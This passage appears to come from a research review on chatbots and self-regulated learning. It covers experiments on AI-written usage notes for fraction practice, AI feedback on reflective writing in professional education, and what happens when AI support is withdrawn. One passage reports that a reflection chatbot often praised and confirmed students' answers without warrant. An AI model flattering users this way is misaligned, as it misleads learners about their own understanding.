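Maier and colleagues applied a similar idea to chatbots. In August 2026, they recruited adults in the United Kingdom for an online experiment on fraction arithmetic, and analysed results from 704 of them, aged 18 to 80. They preregistered the experiment, recording their predictions and planned analysis before collecting any data.

Participants practised on ten problems, seeing the correct solution after each one, and then took a test of six new problems without AI. One group also practised without AI, while the others could chat with an assistant running on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The assistant gave only guidance unless participants explicitly asked for a number or the whole answer, which it then always provided.

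The researchers randomly assigned participants who had the assistant to four groups: notes on their AI use, a reward for effort, both, or neither. In the reward groups, a correct answer earned 10 points if the participant had used no AI or had asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value. The other groups earned 10 points for any correct answer.

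After each practice problem, participants saw a note that an AI had written from their chat record. Its three short parts covered how the person had used the assistant, what that had meant for their practice, and something to notice about their own understanding. Above all, the notes had to inform people without instructing them. The AI was allowed to write, for instance, that "the practice on this one was reading it rather than doing it", but not that the person should do more of the next problem. It was also told not to praise, blame or comment on whether an answer was right. Maier and colleagues worried that participants who felt pushed to use the assistant less would do so to please the researchers, which would look just like better self-regulation.

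| Group | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the complete answer | Practice problems correct | Unaided test problems correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI and notes | 144 | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI and reward | 138 | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI, notes and reward | 139 | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues reported the effects as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 0.5 means the odds were half as high. The notes lowered the odds of asking for a complete answer (0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of getting a test problem right (1.51, 0.98 to 2.33). With notes, the share of problems on which people asked for the answer was about 5 percentage points lower, and the average score on the six-question test was about a third of a question higher.

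These effects are modest and a little uncertain. Both were statistically significant on the preregistered one-sided tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction, but they would have narrowly missed the usual threshold on ordinary two-sided tests.

The reward had no significant effect on answer requests (odds ratio 0.66) or test performance (odds ratio 0.76), but it did make people use the assistant on fewer problems overall. Maier and colleagues suggest that it discouraged people from using AI without helping them decide when AI would be useful. That may be right, but the experiment does not firmly establish that notes reduce answer requests more than rewards do. The reward lowered those requests by about 3 percentage points and the notes by about 5, and both estimates are very uncertain. The difference is clearer on the test, where the average score rose with notes and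 fell with the reward.

The experiment also found little harm from the assistant for the notes to prevent. People who practised with the assistant alone did slightly worse on the test than people who practised without AI, but the difference was not significant, and people with notes did about as well as those without AI. Maier and colleagues think the assistant did little harm because people had to ask for an answer to get one. Fewer than 40% of those with the assistant alone ever asked for one, whereas 61% of participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment reported using the AI mainly to get answers. A small obstacle to getting the answer may therefore protect learning as much as the notes do.

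### What the notes changed

About as many people with notes as without them asked for at least one complete answer. But after asking for one, people without notes asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for those with notes. The notes seem to have done more to interrupt a run of requests than to prevent the first one, although this analysis was exploratory.

They did not improve people's judgement of their own knowledge. Before the test, participants predicted how many problems they would get right. All five groups underestimated their scores, by 0.5 to 0.9 questions on average, and neither this error nor sensitivity differed significantly between groups. These results are also some evidence against the idea that practising with AI makes people overconfident about working alone. But the participants had seen the correct solution to every practice problem and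 knew they would have no AI in the test, so they had better cues than someone who has only read a chatbot's explanation.

People may also have guessed what the researchers wanted, despite the careful wording. Each note came with a chart that placed the problem on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant", and after seeing several, a participant could easily conclude that she was supposed to do more herself. The AI's instructions were not entirely neutral either, since they described bringing one's own work to the assistant for checking as "exactly the behaviour these notes exist to encourage". No group received notes of similar length on another subject, which would have helped separate the effect of the information from the effect of feeling watched.

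The experiment also counted checking as a mild form of help. Under the researchers' rules, a participant who showed her working and asked whether it was right was asking only for guidance, so she kept her full 10 points. She did the arithmetic herself but left the monitoring to the assistant. That may help her learn fractions, but it doesn't give her practice at noticing her own mistakes.

Because the test came straight after practice, nobody knows whether the participants with notes still did better a week later. The test also had no assistant, so it could not measure the skill that the notes most directly concerned, which was making better requests, or show whether it lasted once the notes stopped. The notes did some of the participants' monitoring by keeping track of how much they had handed over, and people might lose track again without them. Roll and colleagues checked for this by watching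 how students used hints on new topics after the comments had ended. Maier and colleagues could do the same by giving people a new topic, the same assistant and no notes.

If the effect lasts, the approach has a practical advantage over a separate study mode, because a chatbot could add such notes without refusing to answer anything. Maier and colleagues therefore suggest that general-purpose assistants could show them by default. In their example, a chatbot solves a student's fifth calculus problem of the week, then points out which step it has been doing for her each time and offers her practice at it.

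### A cycle of AI use and self-doubt

Favero and colleagues propose that poor monitoring and poor help-seeking make each other worse. In their account, a student who lets AI do her thinking makes less effort, and its fluent answers give her the false impression that she has learned. She comes to trust the AI too much and makes fewer decisions herself. Over time she grows anxious and loses confidence in her ability, so she turns to the AI again.

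They illustrate the cycle with the 49 essays by Swiss school students on the question "Does using AI change what it means to learn?", analysing only the first drafts, which the students wrote without AI. Students discussed agency in 43 of the essays, mostly as a loss of independent effort. Emotion was the rarest theme, although the cycle depends on it to bring the student back to the AI. One student wrote that people under stress can slip into casual AI use. Eight students described AI that deepened their thinking, which the cycle does not predict. The essays suggest how such a cycle might work but cannot test it.

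In the experiment with fractions, adults who started out less confident that they could do fractions without AI asked for complete answers more often, as the cycle predicts. But Maier and colleagues measured this confidence before the practice began, so the assistant could not have lowered it. People who are bad at fractions also have good reason both to doubt themselves and to ask for answers. People who generally trusted AI more did not ask for significantly more answers, which is evidence against the part of the cycle that involves trust.

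Students could be overconfident and underconfident at once, as the cycle seems to require, if they are judging different things. In the first experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, participants thought they had solved 16.5 problems with AI and would have solved only 11.6 without it. Someone who believes AI helps that much has a reason to keep using it, even if she never becomes anxious and her own ability never declines. To show that the cycle exists, researchers would need to follow people over weeks or months, with a control group, and find that using AI lowered their confidence in working alone and that this drop then led them to ask for more answers.

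## Reflective writing in adult and professional education

If the care worker qualifies as a nurse, she will probably write about incidents like the missed tablets for the rest of her career. Furzer and Newton (2026) note in *Is reflective writing a valid summative assessment in the era of GenAI?* that education systems worldwide require doctors to reflect, both in training and when they renew their right to practise. Under Germany's standards for teacher education, trainee teachers should use theory to reflect on their work. Ross, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, describes a UK policy that made universities support personal development planning for all students. Some universities graded it, so an adult who goes back to college to study accounting may have to write reflections too.

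The care worker's reflection should help her learn from the handover and show a tutor who was not there that she has learned from it. These aims can conflict, because she may not want a tutor to read an account that would help her learn.

### Schön's reflective practitioner and Gibbs's cycle

Much of this practice goes back to Donald Schön, who argued in a 1983 book that professionals learn a great deal by doing their work, because work with people is unpredictable and often has no technical solution. He distinguished reflection-in-action, which happens during the work, from reflection-on-action, which happens afterwards. If the care worker had noticed during the handover that she was skipping lines and gone back to the top of the sheet, she would have been reflecting in action and would have caught the mistake with the tablets. Her college assignment is reflection-on-action, the kind courses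 mostly grade because it leaves something to read.

In 1988, Graham Gibbs published a six-step cycle that many courses now use as a template. *Metacognition meets AI* (Neshaei, Mejia-Domenzain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps, which the care worker might complete as follows.

| Step | What it covers | The care worker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Description | What happened | I handed over six residents and forgot to say that a doctor had stopped one man's tablets. |
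| Feelings | How she felt at the time | I felt rushed, then awful when my colleague noticed. |
| Evaluation | What went well and badly | I covered the other five residents, but this man could have had a dose that made him fall. |
| Analysis | Why it went that way | I was talking from memory because the day staff were in a hurry. |
| Conclusion | What she learned | I leave things out when I don't follow the sheet. |
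| Action plan | What she will do next time | I will put my finger on each line as I read it out. |

The cycle amounts to six directed prompts in a fixed order. Her first draft included no cause she could control and no specific plan, and the "Analysis" and "Action plan" headings might have led her to notice both gaps without AI. But the headings cannot help her judge whether her analysis is correct. She also has to write under "Feelings" every time, even when an incident left her fairly calm.

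### Students who learn to sound reflective

Teachers complained about formulaic reflections long before students could generate them with chatbots. Boud and Walker (1998), in *Promoting reflection in professional courses*, accepted that reflective activities had often helped people learn. But they also saw courses where reflection had become rule-following, and others where students were pressed to disclose more about themselves than was appropriate for a course.

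*The reflection game* (Macfarlane and Gourlay, 2009) compares the reflections expected of university lecturers taking teaching courses to reality television. *Baby with the Bathwater*, a summary of the article, describes the expected journey as insecurity hidden behind arrogance, followed by a breakdown, an epiphany and gratitude. Another summary, *Reflective assignment, gamed* (2023), lists the article's advice on how to win the game, which includes humbly admitting mistakes at work and then showing a conversion. The care worker could easily follow this advice by writing that she had always thought of herself as a good communicator until the incident shook her to the core. Her real discovery, that she should look at a piece of paper while she talks, is much less dramatic.

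Students have good reason to write this way. Ross points out that their reflective writing is usually compulsory and must meet a teacher's criteria, even though courses often describe it as personal and self-motivated.

*The reflective zombie* (de la Croix and Veen, 2018) describes a thought experiment in which two medical students submit identical reflections, get the same grade and give the same answers to a questionnaire about how reflective they are, although one has reflected and the other has only pretended to. Neither the grade nor the questionnaire can reveal which student reflected. Assessors can also fail to recognise real reflection. A student may think hard about an incident and conclude that she handled it well, which does not fit a template that expects change, or she may have an important insight but lack the words for it.

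De la Croix and Veen recommend dropping checklists, letting students choose how they reflect, and perhaps leaving some reflection ungraded. They also suggest that a ten-minute conversation would probably let a teacher identify a student who is only pretending to reflect, but they give no evidence for this. Their thought experiment shows that a written reflection cannot prove its author reflected, but not how many students are pretending.

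Researchers do not agree on what reflection is. Schaepkens, Veen and de la Croix (2021), in *Is reflection like soap?*, examined 47 earlier reviews of reflection in medical education and found neither a consensus on its meaning nor definite evidence on how to foster it. This is a problem both for courses that grade reflection and for critics who believe that templates reduce it.

### Why beginners may need a template

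A student who has never written a reflection may not benefit from the freedom to do it her own way. Grow (1991), in *Teaching Learners to be Self-Directed*, came to a similar view after his teaching went wrong. He had learned to teach from classes of working schoolteachers, who were very independent. Years later he tried learner-centred methods on journalism students. One of them hated him, and many were passive and wanted him to direct them.

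Grow proposed four stages of self-direction and argued that good teaching matches the learner's stage and prepares her for the next. The last column of this table applies his stages to feedback on the care worker's reflection.

| Self-direction | The learner | Suitable teaching | Possible feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Needs to be told what to do and how | Clear instructions and few choices | "Write one sentence under each of these six headings." |
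| Moderate | Is willing if she sees the purpose | Explanation and encouragement | "Look for a cause you could control, because you can change that one." |
| Intermediate | Has some skill and wants a say | Shared decisions and open-ended work | "Which part of your account are you least sure of?" |
| High | Sets her own goals and standards | Help when she wants it | None until she asks |

Grow sees nothing wrong with being a dependent learner, and he thinks the same person can be at different stages in different subjects. The care worker may need no direction when a resident is frightened at night, but a lot when she has to write 800 words about it. De la Croix and Veen's advice suits students at the later stages, but a beginner might just be lost if a tutor gave her a free choice of format. De la Croix and Veen concede that there may be some merit in going through the motions.

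However, the model supports templates only for a while. Grow wrote that highly directive teaching is bad when teachers give it to the wrong students or use it to keep students dependent. By that standard, a chatbot that still took the care worker through Gibbs's six steps in her third year would probably hold her back.

Grow based the model on a theory of management and his own experience rather than on experiments, and called it "a model, not a law". In a later reply to a critic, he admitted that teachers may find it harder to detect a student's stage than he had first thought. A chatbot that sees only finished drafts has even less evidence of that stage, because six neat paragraphs might come from a confident writer or from a beginner who has followed the headings without understanding them.

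### Worked examples and AI support

Neshaei and colleagues tested whether software could teach people to use Gibbs's cycle. They recruited 100 people with degrees in health or welfare through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants' average age was about 25. Everyone first wrote at least 75 words about an unexpected event at work. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of a program called Reflectium. Each version used one of two teaching methods, with or without AI support.

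Two groups studied worked examples, which were complete reflections with each sentence labelled by its step in the cycle, and then wrote a practice reflection. For one of these groups, an AI program labelled the sentences in the practice reflection and showed which steps were missing. The other two groups learned from an instructor who built up a reflection step by step. For one group the instructor was in a recorded video, and for the other it was an AI chatbot that explained each step, answered questions and asked the learner to write a sentence for that step before moving on.

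Afterwards, everyone wrote about another event at work, this time without using the program. The researchers counted how many of the six steps each text contained. They also scored each text's depth out of four, with one point each for linking thinking to experience, emphasising the thought process, writing in the first person and asking a question.

| Version | People | Steps included, before → after (of 6) | Depth, before → after (of 4) |
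|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples with AI feedback | 24 | 2.67 → 4.25 | 1.88 → 2.67 |
| Worked examples only | 24 | 2.33 → 3.62 | 1.67 → 2.21 |
| Chatbot instructor | 26 | 2.35 → 3.27 | 2.50 → 2.31 |
| Video instructor | 26 | 2.77 → 3.35 | 2.04 → 2.15 |

People who had studied worked examples included significantly more steps than those who had learned from an instructor. This fits the earlier findings that worked examples suit novices. GPT-4o wrote the examples for both groups, so even the version "without AI" used AI-written text to teach people.

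The evidence for AI support is weaker. The support had no significant effect on the number of steps (p = 0.31) or on depth (p = 0.075). It had a significant effect only on a combined score (p = 0.027). The researchers calculated this score by counting the steps but giving zero to any text that showed no sign of reflection beyond using the first person. The average score rose from 2.1 to 4.2 in the group with worked examples and AI feedback, and from 2.0 to 2.6 in the video group.

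It is also unclear which part of the AI versions helped. People who asked for feedback more often did not improve more. The chatbot assessed 156 steps, and people corrected a wrong answer after its feedback in only five cases. Neshaei and colleagues suggest that encouragement from the program may have mattered more than correction. The AI versions also took longer, so people may have learned more because they practised more.

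The feedback was least reliable for analysis, arguably the most important step. The model that labelled English sentences scored about 91 for description but only 10 for analysis, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 100. To work around this, Neshaei and colleagues had the program label the most likely sentence as the missing step if that step still seemed to be missing after the third request for feedback. A learner could therefore see "analysis" highlighted in her text without having explained anything.

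In the final task, people reflected on learning with Reflectium. Neither AI support nor the type of teaching made a significant difference on this task. This suggests that the skill did not transfer well, though people may have had less to say about software than about a bad day at work. In both tests, people were told to reflect straight after the lesson, so the results could not show whether anyone would reflect without being told to after a shift.

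### Feedback from ChatGPT or a lecturer

In a trial in a real course at a German university, Hofmann, Daunicht and colleagues (2025, *Promoting Reflection Skills of Pre-Service Teachers*) had 93 trainee teachers write a reflection on a case study about a problem at school. They randomly assigned 48 to get feedback from ChatGPT and 45 from a lecturer, based on similar criteria. The students then reflected on a second case, and 85 finished. Lecturers scored both reflections on 12 criteria, such as structure, use of professional knowledge and range of perspectives.

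Scores rose by about 0.41 standard deviations between the two reflections, and the rise did not differ significantly between the groups. The ChatGPT group scored about 0.42 standard deviations lower than the lecturer group. Judging by the researchers' description of their statistical model, this gap seems to be from the first reflection, which students wrote before they had any feedback. If so, the gap was not caused by ChatGPT's feedback.

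Hofmann and colleagues conclude that AI feedback can be at least as effective as feedback from experienced lecturers. But the trial had 85 students, so it could have missed a moderate difference. It also doesn't establish that either kind of feedback worked, because every student got one or the other. Students may have improved because it was their second attempt, or because the second case was easier to write about.

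The students had also rated how well they usually planned, monitored and regulated their learning. These ratings did not correlate significantly with the scores for either reflection. Self-ratings are weak evidence, but these do not support the assumption that students who write better reflections are better at regulating their learning.

### Earlier experiments with AI-guided reflection

*Supporting Self-Reflection at Scale with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments run in 2023 with Canadian computer science students, using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are now very old models. The students reflected on what they had understood of an assignment, rather than on an incident at work, and took a supervised exam two weeks later.

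In the first experiment, 145 students completed an assignment with an AI tutor, and half of them then spent at least five minutes reflecting with a chatbot. Those who reflected averaged 57.3 in the exam, compared with 54.0 for the others. The paper's abstract describes this as better performance, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The students who reflected also became more confident, by a margin that just reached significance. Their confidence may not have been well founded, because the chatbot often praised and confirmed their answers, and the researchers did not check whether this was warranted.

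The second experiment compared the chatbot with a form containing three fixed questions and with a selection of lecture slides. Average exam scores were 66.9 with the chatbot, 68.3 with the form and 62.3 with the slides, and the differences were again not significant. These results give no reason to think that a conversation helped more than a form that any college could have written without AI, though a better model might produce better questions.

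Reflection was optional in this experiment, and only 112 of the 1,068 students on the course clicked the link. Kumar and colleagues suggest that those who did may already have been good at regulating their learning. A newer model might not attract the others, since students at EPFL also took little part in coached reflection.

### Whether a written reflection still shows that anyone reflected

Furzer and Newton reviewed 18 publications on AI and reflection in the health professions. They asked whether colleges can still use written reflections to certify what a student has achieved (summative assessment).

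In one study, markers gave reflections by ChatGPT an average of 4.3 out of 6, compared with 2.9 for reflections that pharmacy students had written before ChatGPT existed. Three experienced dental instructors correctly distinguished AI reflections from human ones about 85% of the time, but they judged only 20 of each. In another small study, 28 medical educators could not reliably tell them apart. All of these studies seem to have used unedited AI text, and a student who changed a few details would be harder to catch.

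Qualified professionals also use AI for reflective writing. In a 2024 survey of 211 doctors in the UK, more than half had used AI. The most common purpose was writing reflections for their professional portfolios, which 37% of those who used AI had done. The doctors chose whether to take part, so the true proportion could be quite different.

Furzer and Newton conclude that it is hard to justify grading reflections that people write in their own time. They are right that such a text is now weak evidence that its writer reflected, and de la Croix and Veen's thought experiment suggests that it was always weaker evidence than colleges assumed. AI has made it easier to pretend to reflect, because students who pretended used to have to learn the phrases. In *AI for Reflective Practice*, an essay for Queen Mary University of London, Peiris similarly argues that AI intensifies the old problem of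 students learning what sounds reflective before they learn to question themselves.

Furzer and Newton also write that this use of AI undermines any learning that comes from reflection, but it may not if the person has already reflected. A doctor might talk through a difficult death with a colleague for an hour, decide to change how she breaks bad news, and then have a chatbot write the portfolio entry. Another doctor might give the chatbot one line about the same patient and never think about it again. Their entries could be equally good, and the survey did not measure which case is more common.

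Several publications in the review recommend assessing reflection through discussion instead of essays. If a tutor asked the care worker which line of the sheet she skipped and what was happening then, the care worker could not answer with a general sentence about time pressure. Peiris warns, however, that students who see reflection as a performance will adapt it to any format, and a chatbot could help them rehearse. Discussions also take far more of a tutor's time than essays do.

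Others want to use AI as a coach. Peiris contrasts asking AI for a finished reflection with telling it to ask questions based on Gibbs's cycle, one at a time, and not to write the piece. Furzer and Newton found little evidence for such coaching, and most of it was expert opinion and case studies. In one study, nursing students went through six stages of reflection with ChatGPT and reported that they liked it, but the study had no comparison group and did not measure the quality of what they wrote.

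### Better text and better reflection

Suppose the care worker writes two accounts of the handover. The first is a page long and covers all six of Gibbs's steps. In it she describes her distress, asks "How could I have let this happen?", concludes that communication is vital in a busy team, and resolves to communicate more assertively. The second is a note on the back of the old handover sheet: "Missed his tablets because I looked up when the day staff came in and lost my place. Keep a finger on the line."

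The page would probably score higher than the note on most of the scales in these studies, because the note includes no feelings, evaluation or theory. But the note identifies what went wrong, and she can act on it the next morning. If a chatbot helped her turn the note into the page, her score would rise without any change in her understanding of the handover.

Neshaei and colleagues scored texts for the presence of steps and certain features of language, and Hofmann and colleagues scored texts against a longer list. Neither team tested whether people had understood an event correctly or did anything differently afterwards. This would have been difficult for Hofmann and colleagues, because their students wrote about cases from the course rather than their own teaching. Kumar and colleagues did look beyond the text, but they measured knowledge of databases and programming.

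Scores for text can also miss real benefits. *The reliability characteristics of the REFLECT rubric for assessing reflective capacity*, a study of a marking scheme in medical education, notes that grading may not account for reflection that happens as a result of the writing. The care worker might hand in a vague page and realise only afterwards that she had lost her place on the sheet. Researchers would have to ask her later what she thinks happened, and watch her give another handover, to find out whether AI feedback makes such realisations more or less likely.

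### Who took part in the research

Few of the people in these experiments resemble the care worker. Kumar and colleagues studied undergraduates, and Hofmann and colleagues studied trainee teachers early in their courses. Neshaei and colleagues' program teaches the kind of writing her college wants from her, but she could not have taken part in their experiment because it required a degree in health or welfare. They had tried an early version on 34 students at a vocational school for nursing and care, using the pilot to improve the software and the students' reflections to help train it. They ran the experiment itself on graduates recruited online.

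The results may not carry over to adults who return to study after years of work. They have more experience, so they may need less help working out why something happened and more help with essay conventions. But they may also have explained their mistakes the same way for twenty years, and an open question might only prompt the same explanation again.

People who learn at work also have more to lose by describing a mistake than students, who risk a poor mark. An employee may worry that her manager will read about it. If she pastes the details into a chatbot, she may also reveal confidential information about a patient, a concern that recurs in the publications Furzer and Newton reviewed. She may therefore leave out the details that would make the feedback useful.

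For adults with low literacy, a written reflection may measure writing ability more than reflection. Several paragraphs of written feedback would add to the difficulty. Speech might help. In one case study in the review, a family doctor reflected by talking aloud to ChatGPT. An adult who struggles to write could explain the missed tablets well in conversation and have a chatbot turn her words into prose. The reflection would still be hers, provided that the chatbot added no causes or resolutions of its own.

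## What remains when the AI support is removed

Suppose the care worker's college pays for a chatbot that prompts students through every practice handover, then cancels the contract. Students passed on an average of nine out of ten medication changes with the prompts, and now pass on seven. They depended on the prompts, but the drop doesn't show whether the prompts harmed them. To find out, the college would need to compare them with students who never had the prompts. If those students pass on five changes, the prompts had a lasting benefit. If they pass on seven, the prompts had no lasting effect, and if they pass on eight, the chatbot left the college's students worse off.

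Several researchers have taken AI support away from students or workers and observed what happened. Their results seem to disagree, partly because they did not all use the same kind of comparison group.

### Prompts withdrawn from peer reviewers

In the most relevant of these experiments, which did not involve a chatbot, Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues (2024, *Impact of AI assistance on student agency*) studied 1,625 students in 10 courses who gave feedback on one another's work. For the first four weeks, software checked each comment as a student wrote it. It used rules to detect suggestions, measured similarity in meaning, and compared the comment with the student's earlier ones. If the comment seemed too general or not detailed enough, as "Nice work, very clear" would, the software prompted the student to improve it.

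The students then spent another four weeks reviewing in one of four randomly assigned groups.

| Support in the second four weeks | Quality of students' comments |
|---|---|
| AI prompts, as before | High |
| AI prompts and a self-monitoring checklist | No better than with AI prompts alone |
| Checklist only | Better than with nothing, but not as good as with AI prompts |
| None | Lowest |

Darvishi and colleagues concluded that students tended to rely on the AI rather than learn from it. The University of Virginia's *Impact of AI Assistance on Student Agency*, which recommends the paper to teachers, quotes their remark that this reliance became apparent only after the assistance was removed.

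The software flagged comments that needed more work, much as the message on the care worker's screen made her look at her practice sheet again, but it never wrote a comment for anyone. Four weeks of these prompts gave students plenty of chances to learn what a useful comment contains, yet their comments still got worse when the prompts were removed. This is probably the best evidence so far for de Jong's worry that people who reflect when a system prompts them may not learn to reflect without it.

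The checklist helped, but less than the AI did, which suggests that the students needed more than a reminder. A checklist reminds a student to look at her comment and lists what to look for, but she has to judge the comment herself. Some students presumably misjudged their comments or ticked the boxes without looking.

The results for the group that had both the software and the checklist are harder to interpret. The software was already catching weak comments, so a student who had learned from the checklist to catch her own had little chance to show it. The researchers would have had to take both away afterwards to find out whether the combination taught students to monitor themselves.

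The experiment provides good evidence that students depended on the AI prompts, but no evidence that the prompts eroded their skills. Every student had the prompts for the first four weeks, so the students who lost them could be compared only with students who still had some support. Their comments may have fallen below the standard they would have reached if they had never used the software, or may have returned to that standard.

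Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) object in *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* that Darvishi and colleagues inferred agency, students' ability to direct their own learning, from the quality of their comments instead of measuring it. The objection is fair, because a student with an exam the next morning might deliberately write shorter comments once no software flags them. That would be a decision about her own learning, even if the comments helped her classmates less. But a detailed comment is at least a visible result of checking one's work, and a questionnaire about agency would have had the usual weaknesses of self-reports. PsyPost's *Students tend to rely on AI rather than learn from it* adds that reviewing classmates' work may not represent learning in general.

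### An unrestricted chatbot for school maths

Bastani and colleagues (2025) did include students who never had AI. They divided nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey into three groups for maths practice, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where some of the team work. One group used GPT Base, a chat interface similar to ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints rather than answers. The third had only ordinary resources such as a textbook.

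GPT Base and GPT Tutor both improved students' work during practice, according to the summary by Dai and colleagues. When students later took a test without AI, those who had used GPT Base did worse than those who had never had a chatbot. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, so the harm seems to have come from how readily GPT Base gave answers, not from AI help in general.

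The comparison with a group that never had AI makes this stronger evidence of harm than the peer review experiment. But the harm was to the students' maths, and they probably failed to learn the new material rather than lost what they already knew. The students were also teenagers in compulsory lessons. Adults who pay for a course and study after work may be more willing to put up with hints, though they may also be more tempted to finish quickly.

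Some studies report decline among adults at work. Kewenig and colleagues cite research in which AI assistance had similar effects on professional skills such as spotting signs of disease. They also cite a study of a high-stakes workplace where early gains hid a decline in expert judgement that became apparent only later. This is closer to erosion, because experts have a skill to lose. However, these studies concern skill at the job itself, and Kewenig and colleagues warn that publication bias and differences in method make it too early to reach an overall verdict on AI and learning.

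### Programming feedback that stopped halfway through each module

In other experiments, students who lost the AI did about as well as those who had never had it. Zhou, Pankiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of LLM Feedback on Learner Persistence in Programming*, studied 257 first-semester computer science students at a European university. The course had 14 modules, usually one a week, and 141 optional programming tasks in total. All students saw the standard error messages when their code would not run. For the tasks in the first half of each module, 129 randomly chosen students also got an explanation from GPT-4. The explanations stopped for the second half and resumed at the start of the next module.

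Each explanation covered what the error message meant, how to fix the error, and the general rule behind it. For a missing semicolon, GPT-4's explanation included where the student should add one and a reminder that every statement in the language must end with a semicolon.

The researchers studied persistence, including an unproductive form they called wheel spinning, in which a student submitted at least seven attempts at a task without solving it. The table gives the difference between the GPT-4 group and the control group, adjusted for students' scores on a test at the start.

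| Difference from control group | With explanations | After they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Average final score, out of 100 | +2.9 | +1.6 |
| Tasks solved, percentage points | +2.8 | +1.6 |
| Tasks over the time threshold, percentage points | −9.8 | +1.3 |
| Wheel spinning, percentage points | −2.5 | +1.9 |

Three of these four differences, all but the share of tasks solved, were statistically significant with the explanations, and none were without them. Zhou and colleagues report that almost all the benefits had disappeared.

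That is convincing for time and wheel spinning, where the advantage vanished or slightly reversed. It is less convincing for scores, because the 1.6-point difference has a standard error of 1.9 points. The true difference could be anything from about two points below the control group to five points above it, a range that includes the full original benefit. One significant difference appeared on difficult tasks, where students who had lost the explanations were less likely than the control group to exceed the time threshold. But they had shown no such advantage while they had the explanations, and the researchers made 16 comparisons for the period without them, so one could easily be significant by chance.

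Wheel spinning is the measure closest to self-regulation. A student who submits an eighth failed attempt much like her seventh either hasn't noticed that her strategy isn't working or has noticed and not changed it. The explanations helped students get unstuck, but once the explanations stopped, these students got stuck as often as everyone else. They had not learned to get unstuck on their own, though they were apparently no worse at it either.

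Zhou and colleagues suggest that beginners may find it hard to absorb such feedback, and that they received little of it, since fewer than 10% of submissions contain the kind of error that GPT-4 explained. An earlier trial by two of the same researchers, Pankiewicz and Baker, had a better result. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, by Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), summarises a later trial by the pair, with 248 students. Those who had been getting GPT-4o's feedback took 27 minutes to finish a test without it, compared with 33 for the control group, but their scores were no higher. They may have learned to deal with errors faster, which is useful to a programmer.

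The same summary covers an experiment by Meyer and colleagues on 459 tenth-graders learning English. Feedback from GPT-3.5 improved their revisions of an essay by 0.19 standard deviations. On a new essay, their advantage was 0.13 standard deviations, which was not significant. That is not much smaller than the effect on revisions, so the non-significant result does not prove that nothing carried over.

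### A proof course with exams that students took alone

If students can use AI for homework but not in exams, an ordinary exam can test how they do once the support is removed. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) used the exams from an undergraduate maths course on writing proofs at Carnegie Mellon University. After the first midterm, they gave 75 of 153 students, chosen at random, access to two AI tools. The other 78 got access after the second midterm.

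One tool was a chatbot instructed to ask guiding questions and avoid complete answers, but students could get more explicit help by persisting. In one conversation, a student replied to its questions with "I don't know, tell me" and then "Tell me the answer", and got a more explicit step each time. The other tool commented on particular passages of a student's proof, but only after the student had written an attempt.

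While only the first group had the tools, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher. On the second midterm, which everyone took without AI, the groups did not differ significantly, so there was no significant harm. But students who judged their learning by their homework would have overestimated how much the tools were helping them. Because students got both tools together, this comparison cannot show whether one was better.

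Chen, Judicke and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the two tools by looking at the period after the second midterm, when everyone had access. Every additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with a score about 3 points lower on the third midterm. Use of the other tool had no such association. Students who reported less confidence in their ability in a survey after the first midterm used the chatbot more, which the researchers linked to lower exam scores.

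These results do not quite support the researchers' firm advice against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor. The students chose how much to use each tool, and someone who is lost in the course has more to ask about. The researchers accounted for earlier exam scores and confidence, but a student who fell behind after the second midterm would send more messages and then do badly in the third without the messages having caused it. Requiring an attempt first is still a sensible precaution, since it takes little effort and the student learns where her own proof breaks down.

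Some studies find that AI support improves exam results. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 university students prepare for an exam with rewards for good scores. Students with an AI tutor during the study period scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those with only a textbook. Those who could use the tutor from the start also did better than those who first had to read alone, which does not fit the advice to think before asking. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, undergraduates who learned a new topic with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher than those without it, and still did a week later. These results show that knowledge gained with AI can last, but not whether the students became better or worse at deciding what to study.

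### Planning steps that workers kept using

Kewenig and colleagues' experiment gives the clearest sign that a habit can outlast the prompt for it. Of the 297 workers, 153 had to plan a professional brief before an AI drafted it, using on-screen controls that the AI generated for the task. All 297 then wrote a second brief in the same plain chat window, without the controls.

Workers with the controls wrote briefs that were 0.29 standard deviations better, and their next briefs, written without the controls, were still 0.21 better. Their requests to the AI also set clearer goals and divided the task more thoroughly than those of workers who had never seen the controls. So they seem to have kept doing some of the planning that the controls had required, at least for an hour or so.

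But the workers still had the AI in the second task. Someone who tells an AI more precisely what she wants gets a better draft, so her brief can improve even if she would have written no better alone. The second task therefore measured how well people directed an AI without being told how. That is a form of self-regulation, and it may be the most important one for people who use AI a lot at work, but it isn't the same as coping without the AI, which the care worker has to do in the corridor.

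The workers' own accounts do not suggest any deeper change. The planning controls made a significant difference to only one of 13 questionnaire items about metacognition, which is not much more than chance would produce. The improvement in recall three days later is also uncertain, since only about half the workers came back for the test. Those who returned may differ from those who didn't, and in different ways in the two groups, so the comparison is no longer properly random. Kewenig and colleagues had not preregistered the study.

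*Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of chatbot interfaces that guided students in writing their requests. The students' requests improved while they had the guidance but went back to normal when it was removed.

### Two tutors in a robotics course

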